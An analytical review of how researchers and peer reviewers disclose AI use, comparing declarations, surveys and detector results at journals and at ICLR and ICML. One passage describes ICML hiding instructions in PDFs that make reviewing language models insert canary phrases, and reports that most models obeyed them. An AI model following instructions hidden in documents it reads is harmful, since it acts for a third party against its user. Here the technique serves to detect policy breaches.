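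He and Bu used the corpus method of Liang and colleagues, which estimates a collection's overall AI share without identifying individual papers. They divided that estimate by the share of papers with a declaration. Their ratio of 40 and declared rate of 0.43% imply an AI share of about 17%. The AI estimate came from the abstracts of a much larger set of papers than the one they searched for declarations, so the ratio compares overall shares from two different collections.

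The AI share also measures text rather than papers, so more than 17% of papers may contain some AI text. That difference, if anything, makes the ratio too low. The problems with the count of declarations are more serious, and most of them make the ratio too high.

He and Bu's sample includes 40,497 papers from 2023 but only 4,513 from 2025, so the 0.43% is based on at most 19 declarations. With so few, chance alone could have produced a ratio anywhere from about 25 to nearly 70. The sample also over-represents open-access journals. Journals in which more than three-quarters of the articles are open access published two-thirds of the papers in the sample, but only 27% of those in the full dataset.

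The search by He and Bu may also have missed some declarations. The article's main text describes declarations in the methods and acknowledgements, and the supplementary material shows that their software also looked for ethics statements, disclosures and headings such as "AI declaration". Some publishers print a separate AI statement, which the software could miss under a heading like "Declaration of generative AI use", because its pattern for AI headings requires "AI" to come before "declaration". It could still have found such a statement if it treated the text as part of the preceding section.

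The closest thing to a published reply is a new count by Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*. He drew a random sample of articles from 250 engineering journals, including subscription journals, and added open-access articles where he could not obtain enough others. He weighted the 12,866 articles to represent the whole literature. He counted only statements that the authors had used an AI tool on the text, and read every stored document his search found. He found no such statements in articles from before 2023, and only one article from 2023 had one. The share of articles with a statement then rose to 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025.

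Most of these statements came from Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate AI declaration in the manuscript. In 2025, 7.0% of its articles had one, compared with 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at both IEEE and Wiley, and none at the American Chemical Society or the Royal Society of Chemistry. Without Elsevier, the 2025 share was 1.3%. Cokyasar suggests that He and Bu found so few declarations because their downloads were mostly open-access copies, while his sample included Elsevier's subscription articles. This probably explains much of the difference, but the dates also matter. His 3.7% covers all of 2025, when declarations were becoming more common, so the fairest comparison is with He and Bu's 0.43% for the first quarter, not their overall 0.1%.

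If the declared rate in early 2025 had been 3.7% instead of 0.43%, the estimated AI share of 17% would have been less than five times as high. Engineering is only one field, so this does not correct the ratio for science as a whole, but it shows how much the result depends on which publishers are sampled. The broader finding that declarations lag far behind use still holds. In Cokyasar's data, words typical of AI writing appeared about twice as often in article bodies after ChatGPT's release as before it, while 1.7% of the later articles acknowledged AI help with the text.

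The 40 to 1 ratio also does not measure compliance, because it includes papers from journals that had no identifiable policy on authors' AI use. A few journals explicitly do not require a declaration. The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, for example, does not require one because its editorial office "is not able to screen the use of AI tools consistently". Two-thirds of the declarations that He and Bu found were in journals with a policy, but these journals made up about 70% of their list, so there is little sign that a policy made authors more likely to declare.

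### Declared use at medical journals

Medical publishers that ask every author directly about AI use receive more declarations than readers find in print, though still few. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), an account of two research letters in *JAMA*, gives the latest figures for JAMA Network, where authors declared AI use in 3.3% of the more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to 13 journals between August 2023 and October 2025. The rate rose from 1.71% to 5.97% over that period. About two-thirds of the declared uses were correcting or refining language, just under 14% were statistical modelling or other data analysis, and only 5.5% were drafting.

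BMJ Group, another large medical publisher, made its questions about AI use compulsory in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) examined 25,114 submissions to 49 of its journals from then until November. Authors declared AI use in 1,431 of them (5.7%), and the monthly rate rose from 4.5% in April to 7.3% in October. Of those who declared it, 87% had used AI to improve their writing, and 31% did not name the tool.

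Neither letter compared the declarations with a detector's results. AlFayyad and colleagues point to surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their research, and conclude that authors may be underreporting. The gap between the surveys and the declarations suggests underreporting but exaggerates it, because the surveys asked about a person's work in general, while a declaration concerns one manuscript. A researcher who uses AI for one paper in five would count as a user in the survey and could truthfully answer "no" for the other four. Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA Network study, nevertheless called AI use "absolutely underreported", and AACR's figures support him. The detector flagged abstracts by cancer researchers, who write for similar journals under similar rules, four times as often as those researchers declared AI use.

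### Declared use at computer science conferences

Computer scientists declare AI use far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an AI statement in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and in 40% of papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference. These figures slightly overstate declared use, because some authors stated that they had used no AI. Even so, ICLR's 64% is more than ten times the rate at JAMA Network in October 2025, shortly after the ICLR deadline.

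Differences in actual AI use cannot explain most of that gap. Even if every ICLR author had used AI, that would be less than three times the 36% that the detector flagged at AACR earlier that year. Different disclosure rules explain part of it. ICLR's 2026 rule covered even routine language editing, which nearly all the ICLR statements mention, while JAMA Network has exempted grammar and spelling checks. Computer scientists may also be more comfortable declaring AI use. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite research that found more openness to both AI and disclosure in quantitative and experimental fields.

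Computer scientists often declare AI uses that they consider minor. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 of them to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI help with 21 research tasks. The respondents rated disclosure as usually necessary for proposing hypotheses and creating synthetic data, but rarely necessary for editing a paper to improve its readability. Yet the uses that authors declared most often were polishing text and editing code. So even if many authors declare AI use, they may be leaving out the uses that readers most want to know about.

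For ICLR 2027, every submission had to contain a section on AI use. Leysen and colleagues read this section in 160 randomly chosen papers and found none that reported using no AI. They classified the papers by the most extensive use that each one declared:

| Most extensive declared use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Help with the text, literature search or figures | 61 |
| Help with code | 37 |
| Help with the research, such as ideas, analysis or proofs | 37 |
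| Research work that AI did largely on its own, such as running experiments | 24 |
| AI only as part of the method under study | 1 |

All 160 papers reported using AI, so it is unlikely that more than about 2% of all submissions reported using none. The year before, 36% of submissions had contained no AI statement. Some of those authors presumably had not used AI, and use must have grown in the meantime. But the compulsory section also meant that an author who wanted to conceal AI use in 2027 had to write something false, whereas in 2026 the author could leave out the statement, and a reader could not tell whether that meant "no AI" or "no answer".

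The sample cannot show whether authors described their AI use accurately. An author who let a model run the experiments and declared only "language polishing" would be counted among the 61 in the first row. When a statement was vague, Leysen and colleagues assigned it the lowest level of AI use consistent with its wording, so the table may understate the extent of AI use even where authors were honest.

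### When an undeclared flag breaks no rule

A flagged paper without a declaration is under-declared only if the rules required the author to declare that use. According to Gray, the most widely accepted position is that copy-editing does not need to be disclosed. He points out that this position is hard to police, because it leaves authors to decide whether a model merely edited their text or did more. Neither AACR's detector nor He and Bu's method can tell editing from writing, so their results cannot show whether a model did more than edit.

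Exempting some uses of AI can greatly reduce the minimum amount of rule-breaking implied by the totals. At least 75% of AACR's flagged manuscripts were undeclared. Suppose that 40% of the flagged abstracts had only been edited or translated with AI, that the rules exempted this, and that none of those authors declared it. The minimum share of flagged manuscripts whose authors broke the rule would then be 35%. If 75% were exempt and undeclared, the minimum would be zero. This calculation leaves out AI use in the rest of the manuscript, which the authors might still have had to declare.

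How many flagged abstracts were only edited depends partly on where AACR set its threshold. Saha and colleagues found that when a model had lightly polished a review, Pangram classified it as AI-written only 3% of the time. If the same held for abstracts, light polishing could explain only about 3 of the 36 percentage points, even if every author had done it. But Pangram classified another fifth or so of the polished reviews as "mixed", and AACR's count includes abstracts with intermediate scores. Only 7 of the 40 pre-ChatGPT abstracts that were wrongly flagged scored 0.9 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Permitted editing could therefore account for a substantial part of the 36%, though probably not most of it. Translation and heavier rewriting could account for more.

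AACR has a similar rule for abstracts submitted to its 2026 annual meeting. According to Enago's summary, *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*, authors may use AI to help translate text they wrote themselves, but must disclose its use if it produces new text. A detector could flag both a translated abstract and a generated one, though only the second would require disclosure. Journals that adopted this rule would need to know what the author had given the model before treating a flag as evidence of a breach.

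Researchers also disagree about which uses of AI are appropriate and which should be disclosed. After the JAMA Network figures appeared, Mahajan asked in the letter *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions* whether scientists had ever agreed on what counts as appropriate use. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions—Reply* accepted that this is increasingly difficult to define, and suggested that declared rates are low because authors differ over which uses they should disclose. That could explain why someone wouldn't declare that a model had shortened a paragraph, but it probably doesn't explain a missing declaration for an abstract that a model wrote from scratch, because almost any disclosure rule would cover that.

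## Declared, admitted and detected AI use among peer reviewers

Peer reviewers declare AI use even less often than authors do. Among the 13 JAMA Network journals that Perlis and colleagues examined, *JAMA Network Open* had the highest declared rate for reviewers, at 0.9%, compared with 4.1% for authors. *JAMA Psychiatry* came next with 0.8%. Reviewers who declared AI use took an average of 12.6 days to return a review, slightly longer than the 11.8 days other reviewers took, so they do not appear to have handed the work to a chatbot to save time.

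Perlis and colleagues did not run a detector on the reviews, so the nearest comparison comes from AACR, whose journals banned generative AI from peer review in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on 7,211 reviewer comments from 2024, and it flagged 348 of them (4.8%) as containing AI text. If the detector's error rate was the same as on older comments, only two or three of those flags would be mistakes. The detected rate is about five times the highest declared rate at JAMA Network, though the journals and their reviewers differ.

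It is unclear how much AACR's ban achieved. Evanko and Di Natale report that detections in reviewer comments fell by more than 50% in the last quarter of 2023, after the ban, but they give the counts as 46 and 34, a fall of 26%. A change in the number of reviews cannot explain the mismatch. With those counts, the detected share would have halved only if AACR had received nearly 50% more reviews in the later quarter, and its totals imply a steady 1,800 to 1,900 a quarter. One of the published figures is therefore probably wrong. If the counts are right, the fall is small enough that it could be due to chance. Either way, it did not last, since the 348 detections in 2024 averaged 87 a quarter, nearly twice the number before the ban.

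### What reviewers say in surveys

Reviewers report far more AI use when asked about their reviewing in general than when asked about a particular review. In IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), 113 of 348 researchers in the physical sciences (32%) said they had used AI tools to help with peer review at some point. Of these, 73 had used a tool to improve the flow and grammar of a finished review, 46 to digest or summarise the article, and 30 to translate a review into English. Fifteen had used one to expand a short review or a list of points. Six had uploaded a whole article and asked for a report, and six had done so with part of an article.

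Reviewers in software engineering gave similar answers. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) surveyed 120 reviewers anonymously, and 50 of them (42%) said they used language models when reviewing. Of those 50, 39 wanted help with presentation and 22 with sounding more polite. Eleven had a model summarise the paper, four had it list the paper's key issues, and one had it draft a full review.

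Like the surveys of authors, these describe people's habits rather than individual reviews, so their percentages cannot be compared directly with JAMA Network's 0.9%. If the 32% who reported using AI in IOP Publishing's survey each used it for a quarter of their reviews, 8% of the reviews would involve AI. That is still far above any rate at JAMA Network, but the fields differ and both surveys are small. Bogner and Verdecchia also recruited partly through personal contacts and social media. The surveys are more useful for learning what reviewers use AI for. Most reviewers who use AI say they use it on their own prose.

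### ICLR 2026, where nobody counted the declarations

In 2026, ICLR required reviewers and area chairs to disclose any use of a language model, even for grammar. Because it also publishes its reviews, ICLR should have been the ideal place to compare reviewers' declarations with a detector's results.

In November 2025, while reviewers and authors were still discussing the papers, Emi (2025) reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that the detector Pangram had classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half of all reviews. Emi, who works for Pangram Labs, also ran the detector on ICLR's 2022 reviews, where it wrongly reported light AI editing in about one review in 1,000 and classified none as fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues object that the 21% probably includes notes that reviewers expanded with AI. This matters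 for judging misconduct, but reviewers had to declare every use of AI. If Pangram was right that over half of the reviews involved AI, roughly 38,000 or more should have come with a declaration.

Nobody appears to have published how many ICLR reviewers declared using AI. ICLR's retrospective gives the number of reviews (76,139) and reviewers (18,054) and explains how the organisers used detectors, but it does not include a count of reviewers' declarations. Mohapatra and Pruthi counted only statements by paper authors. Since the reviews are public, a researcher could at least search their text for declarations.

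ICLR used detectors to find AI-written reviews rather than relying on declarations. The organisers ran two detectors on every review and emailed area chairs about those that both had flagged as entirely model-written. They asked the area chairs to treat this as one sign of low quality, because they did not want to punish reviewers whose judgements were reasonable. In an earlier response to complaints about AI-written work, ICLR had threatened to reject papers that failed to disclose extensive use of a language model. It had threatened reviewers with penalties for false claims, invented references and very poor reviews. A reviewer who submitted a competent review without disclosing AI use therefore faced little risk of a penalty.

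AI use in ICLR reviews had been rising before the rule. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) estimated that a model had substantially modified 26.65% of the reviews for ICLR 2025 but only 3.31% of the papers. The share of reviews had almost doubled in a year. They applied the word-frequency method of Liang and colleagues to single documents and counted those with an estimated AI share above 15% of the text. The method is unreliable for one short review, so the total is rough, but the wide gap between reviews and papers suggests people in this field rely on AI more for reviewing than for writing papers. Outside computer science, *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites a study that classified about 12% of reviews at the journal *Nature Communications* as AI-generated in 2025, compared with about 20% at ICLR.

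### Two policies at ICML 2026

The most informative evidence comes from ICML 2026, which received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. The organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and measured AI use under the ban in three ways. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*.

The *conservative policy* banned language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling or grammar checkers. The *permissive policy* let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text. They could also upload the paper if the tool did not train on it and limited how long it kept the data. They could not ask a model for strengths and weaknesses, key points, an outline, questions for the authors or a full review.

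ICML chose this arrangement because its reviewers disagreed about LLM use. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of two samples of past reviewers, which received 150 and 74 replies. In the smaller survey, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited permission. The organisers also asked how well people who wanted permission would obey a ban. They concluded that non-compliance would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", but warned that respondents might have given the answer that sounded more moral.

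For 29% of papers in the main track, which excludes opinion pieces, the authors demanded the conservative policy. Of the 16,824 reviewers ICML asked, 16% preferred the conservative policy, 34% preferred the permissive one and half would accept either. ICML placed nobody who preferred the permissive policy under the ban, so all main-track reviewers under the ban had asked for it or agreed to it, apart from 486 people whom area chairs recruited late.

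The organisers randomised both reviewers and papers. They randomly assigned reviewers who would accept either policy, and whose papers all allowed the permissive one, to the conservative policy, which banned AI use (1,008 reviewers), or the permissive policy, which allowed limited use (912). Separately, they moved a random 10% of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy to the conservative one.

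The review form also required every reviewer in the main track to affirm that they had "strictly followed" their assigned policy and understood that a breach could lead ICML to reject their own papers. Under the conservative policy, this meant declaring that they had used no language model. The only available answer was "Affirmed", so declared use under that policy was necessarily zero.

### Three measures of the same ban

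To detect AI use, ICML hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain that they drew the two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never write both by accident. They estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban on AI use, and they also checked every flagged review by hand. They caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 of the flagged reviews, and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of them.

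Those 795 reviews were about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 written under the ban. The marks are close to proof of AI use, but a review without them may still have involved AI. In trials before the deadline, most models obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. But to be detected, a reviewer also had to upload the PDF, copy the model's output into the form and fail to notice two odd phrases. The method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues concede that it may catch only the most careless users.

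The second measure, *admitted use*, is AI use that people report in an anonymous survey, where nobody can tie the answer to a person or a text. In July 2026, two months after the decisions, ICML invited its reviewers to take such a survey. Of the 732 respondents who said they had been under the conservative policy, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5% of the 425 who said they had been under the permissive policy.

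For the third measure, Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each of the two groups of randomly assigned reviewers. It classified 48.2% of the reviews under the ban and 35.4% of those under the permissive policy as human-written, and the rest as AI-generated or mixed.

| Measure | Conservative policy (ban) | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
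| Reviewers who admitted using a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not classify as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

Where ICML allowed AI, more reviewers admitted using it than Pangram's results would suggest. One would expect this gap if reviewers answered honestly, because Pangram misses many reviews polished with AI and cannot detect that a reviewer asked a model to explain a theorem. Pangram had the same limitations where ICML banned AI, yet the share of reviews in which it found AI was more than twice the share of reviewers who admitted using it.

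The survey counts reviewers and Pangram's figures count reviews, but this difference makes the reversal harder to explain. A reviewer who used AI for one of four reviews counts as a user in the survey but adds three human-written reviews to Pangram's total. As long as reviewers write similar numbers of reviews, the share of reviewers who used AI at least once cannot be smaller than the share of reviews that involved it. For example, if half the reviews under the ban involved AI, at least about half the reviewers must have used it.

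The permissive group also gives a rough idea of how much AI use Pangram misses. In that group, 91.5% of reviewers admitted using AI, while 64.6% of reviews were not classified as human-written, a ratio of about 0.71. If only the 22.5% of reviewers who admitted using AI under the ban had used it, the same ratio would predict that Pangram would find AI in about 16% of reviews. It found AI in 51.8%, which implies that about 73% of reviewers under the ban used it. This assumes that they used AI for the same tasks and as often as reviewers in the permissive group. If they mostly had it write text, which Pangram detects more easily, 73% is too high. Even if Pangram missed nothing, the rate would be about half.

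The measures also give different estimates of how well the ban worked. AI use was 75% lower under the ban than under the permissive policy when measured by reviewers' admissions, 48% lower when measured by the hidden marks, and only 20% lower when measured by Pangram.

### Other explanations for the gap

Part of the disagreement could arise because the survey and the Pangram test covered different people. The survey was open to all reviewers, while the 1,000 reviews came from people who had been willing to work under either policy. Kim and colleagues also tested smaller samples from the other groups. Pangram classified 29.0% of reviews as human-written among reviewers who had asked for the permissive policy and received it, and 59.0% among those who had asked for the ban. Even in the latter group, then, about four in ten reviews were not classified as human-written. Weighting each group by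 its number of reviewers puts the share not classified as human-written at about 50% under the ban and 70% under the permissive policy, so the reversal remains.

ICML excluded the reviewers it had caught using AI, which lowered the rate of admitted AI use. About 11,300 reviewers were under the conservative policy, so counting all 506 excluded reviewers as AI users would raise the rate from 22.5% to about 26%.

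Reviewers who did not report their policy are a bigger problem. In the survey, 124 said they were unsure which policy they had been under, and another 30 skipped the question. Of the 662 reviewers who admitted using a language model, 554 were in the two policy groups, so the other 108 must be among these 154. Some may have forgotten their policy, and others may have preferred not to say they had broken it. If all 108 had been under the ban and the other 46 had not, the admitted rate under the ban would be 32.5%. Adding back the excluded violators would bring it to about 36%, still well short of half.

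A more innocent explanation is that reviewers used grammar checkers, many of which now run on language models. The conservative policy exempted inadvertent use of these tools, so a reviewer could have answered "no" in good faith even if one had rewritten some sentences. But Saha and colleagues found that Pangram classified only about a quarter of polished reviews as anything other than human. Even if every reviewer who denied AI use had used such a tool, this would add at most 20 percentage points to the 22.5% who admitted it, for a total of about 42%. Tools that rewrite more heavily could add more, but their use is harder to call inadvertent.

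False positives could explain the gap only if Pangram misclassified at least 38% of the reviews by people who truthfully denied using AI, far more than any test has found. Emi's own test on old ICLR reviews gave an error rate of about 0.1%, and AACR's independent test on reviewer comments gave 0.03%. Both tests used reviews written before ChatGPT. Reviewers who now read model-written prose every day may have begun to write a little like it, which could make current error rates somewhat higher, but hardly several hundred times higher.

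The survey's most serious weakness is its low response rate. Only about 7% of reviewers answered, and better reviewers were overrepresented, since 41% of respondents had received ICML's Gold award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Kim and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, which barely changed the admitted rate under the ban (23.3%), but they could not correct for a reluctance to answer at all. A reviewer who had broken the ban and had seen ICML reject hundreds of papers for that reason might well have ignored the invitation.

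Nonresponse could explain the gap only if rule-breakers in particular skipped the survey, since AI users under the permissive policy answered freely. The response rate would then have been lower under the ban than under the permissive policy, but the number of respondents who reported each policy was about 6.5% of the reviewers under it. Reviewers who were proud of having obeyed the ban may have been especially keen to answer, so this check is imperfect. Still, it suggests that at least some reviewers who had used AI took the survey and denied it. Whether rule-breakers skipped the survey or denied using AI, it underestimates banned use, and the true rate was probably at least about twice the admitted rate.

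### A signed promise and an anonymous answer

Even the 22.5% is much more than ICML could have learned from reviewers' signed statements. All main-track reviewers had affirmed under their own names that they followed their policy, but some admitted the opposite in an anonymous survey. A reviewer who admits AI use anonymously therefore might not declare it on a review form, where an area chair could read the answer and the conference could act on it.

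ICML required reviewers under both policies to tick the box, so every completed form carried the same answer and the box could not distinguish one review from another. It may still have discouraged some reviewers from using AI, and it gave ICML firmer grounds for punishing those it caught. The experiment cannot show either effect because it had no comparison group without the box.

Many reviewers under the permissive policy had also signed a false statement, since 36.5% of them admitted in the survey to at least one use that the policy explicitly forbade. About 24% had brainstormed feedback, questions or edge cases with a model, 16% had it draft an outline or parts of the review, and 15% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. Others reported uses that the policy did not mention, such as checking technical correctness (41%) and expanding notes into full text (23%).

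The 36.5% probably leaves out some breaches. In its published examples, ICML forbids asking a model to summarise the paper, but the survey had no separate option for this. Reviewers who did this would most naturally have ticked "understanding the paper", which Kim and colleagues counted as allowed. In the surveys before the conference, summarising was the most common planned use that ICML later forbade. Reviewers may also have uploaded papers to tools that store or train on them. Most named the tool they had used, usually ChatGPT, but Kim and colleagues could not tell from the names and subscription types whether the tool's settings met the privacy rule.

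The only evidence on whether reviewers checked the model's output is what they reported themselves. Among those who had used AI, 84% said they had read and verified the output very or extremely carefully, and 83% said they would stand behind at least all the substantive claims in their reviews. Kim and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which reviewers' confidence in their own reviews did not correlate with objective measures of quality, such as the absence of false claims.

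### Effects on scores and decisions

Kim and colleagues found that the policy had almost no effect on the outcome, which might suggest that it doesn't matter whether reviewers tell the truth about AI. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it had randomly moved to the conservative policy and 26.5% of those that stayed under the permissive one. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, and reviewers were equally confident. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, partly because of their length. When Kim and colleagues compared reviewers under different policies on the same 940 papers, the scores differed by 0.002 points and the quality ratings did not differ measurably.

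However, these results show the effect of assigning a policy, not of using AI. By Pangram's count, the ban lowered the share of reviews involving AI by only 13 percentage points. If using AI raised the score a reviewer gives by half a point, that difference in use would change the average score by about 0.06, which is within the experiment's margin of error of ±0.07. If the survey answers were accurate instead, and the ban had lowered AI use by 69 percentage points, the experiment would rule out any effect of AI use larger than about 0.1 points. How reassuring the result is therefore depends on whether the detector or the reviewers' own account is more accurate.

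Studies that compare reviews directly find higher scores where AI was involved. Emi found that scores at ICLR 2026 rose with the amount of AI in the review, and took this as a sign that reviewers were letting the model judge the paper. Sharma and colleagues compared ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025, adjusting for research area. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.25 points higher than in other reviews for papers written without AI, and 0.63 points higher for AI-assisted papers. Further analysis suggested that AI-assisted reviews scored weak papers more leniently, whether or not the papers were AI-assisted, and that AI-assisted papers were more often weak. Neither study randomised who used AI, so lenient reviewers may simply use it more.

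### Area chairs

The area chairs who read the reviews use AI too. Of the 160 who answered ICML's survey, 75 (47%) had used a language model for their duties. ICML had given them no specific guidance on AI, and some of those who did not use it said they were unsure whether they were allowed to. Among the 72 who described how they used it, 47% had polished their writing with it and 46% had used it to pull together the views of different reviewers. Only 6% had used it to draft parts of the meta-review, the report in which an area chair sums up the reviews and recommends a decision.

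A model's summary of the reviews can shape which objections an area chair takes seriously. Sharma and colleagues found that, for papers with equivalent reviewer scores, AI-assisted meta-reviews recommended acceptance more often than human-written ones. When the researchers had a model write meta-reviews entirely on its own, the results tended to be harsher, so the area chairs had probably not just passed on the model's verdict.

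## How unclear questions and faulty memory produce wrong declarations

People can make false declarations without lying. Survey researchers often divide answering a question into four steps, following an account psychologist Roger Tourangeau developed in the 1980s. A person has to understand the question, recall the relevant facts, judge how they bear on the question, and give a response. An honest person can go wrong at any of the first three steps.

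Suppose a review form has a box labelled "I used AI tools in preparing this review". A reviewer who wrote every sentence herself leaves it empty. But a grammar tool that runs on a language model rephrased several of her sentences, and she read the AI summary at the top of a search page while looking for related work. Three weeks before filling in the form, she had also asked a chatbot to explain one of the paper's proofs.

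She may have misunderstood the question. To her, "AI tools" means chatbots, and she had the grammar tool long before ChatGPT. Whether the grammar tool counts depends on the venue. ICML's ban exempted inadvertent AI use through grammar checkers and web search. But ICLR 2026 and COLM 2026, a conference on language models, required reviewers to disclose AI use "whether cosmetic or not", as Kim and colleagues note.

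She may also have forgotten the chat about the proof. It lasted a few minutes, none of her text came from it, and she has finished three other reviews since.

Or she may remember the search summary but decide that it doesn't count, because she never asked for it and only skimmed it. Yet it led her to an earlier paper that she now criticises the authors for overlooking. The form sets no threshold for what counts, so she has to choose her own.

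She could still decide at the final step to conceal what she knows, but all of these errors can happen without concealment. Similar errors can produce a false "yes". A reviewer may tick the box because she thinks it covers ordinary spellchecking, even though the venue exempts it.

### Rules that leave the details open

Many conferences give authors little help in understanding the question. Of the 35 computer science conferences where Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure guidelines, 29 borrow closely from the policies of professional societies. ACM and ACL give some guidance on when authors must disclose AI use, while AAAI and IEEE ask them to disclose any use. Most of these policies don't specify what details a declaration must contain. IEEE is an exception, requiring authors to name the AI system, identify the sections with AI-generated content and briefly explain the level of use, according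 to *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026). All four societies have made only minor changes to their policies since 2023, even though AI tools can now do far more.

Twenty-one of the conferences draw on ACM's policy. ACM offers an example disclosure in which authors state that they used ChatGPT to generate sections of the work, "including text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." An author who copied this would declare nearly every possible use without telling readers which ones occurred.

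Researchers also disagree about which uses of AI need disclosing. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, 109 computer scientists rated 21 tasks from 1 (AI help need not be disclosed) to 5 (disclosure is always needed), and the average across tasks was 2.95. Generating synthetic data sets scored highest, at 4.02, and proposing a title or keywords scored lowest. Drafting parts of a paper scored about 2.95, so respondents thought authors only sometimes needed to disclose it.

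The ratings also depended on how much of the work the author had done. On average, respondents rated disclosure 0.44 points less necessary if the author did most of the work and closely checked the AI's output, and 0.49 points more necessary if the AI did most of the work and the author supervised it loosely. This 0.93-point difference is larger than the gap between drafting text and proposing hypotheses (3.54). The distinction is reasonable, but people have to apply it to themselves, and an author who overestimates their own share of the work may honestly conclude that there is nothing to declare.

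These ratings are only a rough guide to what reviewers think, because Mohapatra and Pruthi left peer review off their list of tasks and 56 of the 109 respondents had less than a year's experience of reviewing. But reviewers are unsure about the boundary too. When Kim and colleagues asked ICML reviewers whether any of their AI use might have been inappropriate, those who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline use often said they had not known where the line was.

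The wording of a question can exclude much of what reviewers do with AI. Among ICML reviewers who had used a language model, 74% had used it to polish their text and 67% to understand the paper. If a form asked whether AI had helped to "write" the review, a reviewer who had only asked for explanations could truthfully answer "no". A form that listed separate tasks would avoid this misunderstanding, though reviewers could still forget how they had used AI.

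Authors' declarations hardly follow these ratings. Authors declared editing the paper in 96.5% of the AI statements at ICLR 2026 and 81.4% of those at EMNLP 2025, but synthetic data in only 2.1% and 2.5%. Far more authors polish text than generate data, so this gap does not show that authors concealed their use of synthetic data.

### Statements that would fit any paper

A declaration can be true but give the reader almost no information. Xexéo gives the example "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript". A reader cannot tell whether AI checked the grammar or shaped the argument, or whether the author reviewed its output.

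Longer statements can be just as uninformative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 submissions to ICLR 2026. In it, the authors state that a language model refined the language and improved readability, that it played no part in the ideas, methods or experiments, and that they take full responsibility for the content. This covers everything most survey respondents wanted in a declaration. The papers had no authors in common, and the detector Pangram flagged the statement as AI-generated. It may have come directly from a chatbot, or authors may have shared a template written by a chatbot.

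The statement could be accurate for many of the 95 papers, since polishing is a common use of AI. But a declaration is informative only if authors who had used AI differently would have written something else. Authors who paste in ready-made text may never have considered what they used AI for. The compulsory "Affirmed" box at ICML had the same weakness, because every reviewer had to give the same answer.

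The 95 copies make up less than 1% of the 12,577 statements from ICLR. However, exact copies are the easiest to find, and a chatbot will usually word a disclosure statement differently for each author who asks for one. Almost half of the ICLR statements also listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI. Such denials are often the hardest part of a declaration to test, and survey respondents considered them the least necessary detail.

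### What people remember about their AI use

People can forget within a week what came from a model. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and then write a sentence about each idea. Participants did each stage sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they had to say whether they had used AI to come up with the idea and whether they had used it to write the sentence.

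Participants had the most trouble when they had used AI for only one of the two stages. Compared with work they had done entirely alone, their odds of correctly naming the source of an idea were 95% lower if the idea came from AI and they had written the sentence themselves, and 86% lower if the idea was their own and they had used AI for the sentence. If, for example, people correctly named the source of 90% of the ideas in their unaided work, these reductions would bring them down to about 31% and 56%. Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

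Many reviewers mix their own work with a model's in a similar way, for example by having it expand their notes. It is easier to remember using the model than who thought of each point. The experiment therefore gives little reason to doubt a reviewer's declaration of having used AI, but more reason to doubt an added claim that "all the criticisms are my own".

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared people's accounts of their AI use with their chat histories. The 52 participants first reported how they used chatbots for personal questions, such as whether to change jobs, and then donated histories containing about 140,000 prompts. The researchers used a language model to sort the requests into eight roles. In four of these, the chatbot supplied an interpretation, verdict, decision or finished message. In the other four, it gave information or help that people could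 use to reach their own conclusions.

Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role they used most; random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. They were especially likely to overlook roles in which they asked for the chatbot's judgement. When such a role was among a person's three most common, the person omitted it or ranked it near the bottom in 49% of cases, compared with 19% for roles in which people kept the judgement to themselves. Asking the chatbot to make a decision ranked first in the chat histories but third in the participants' reports.

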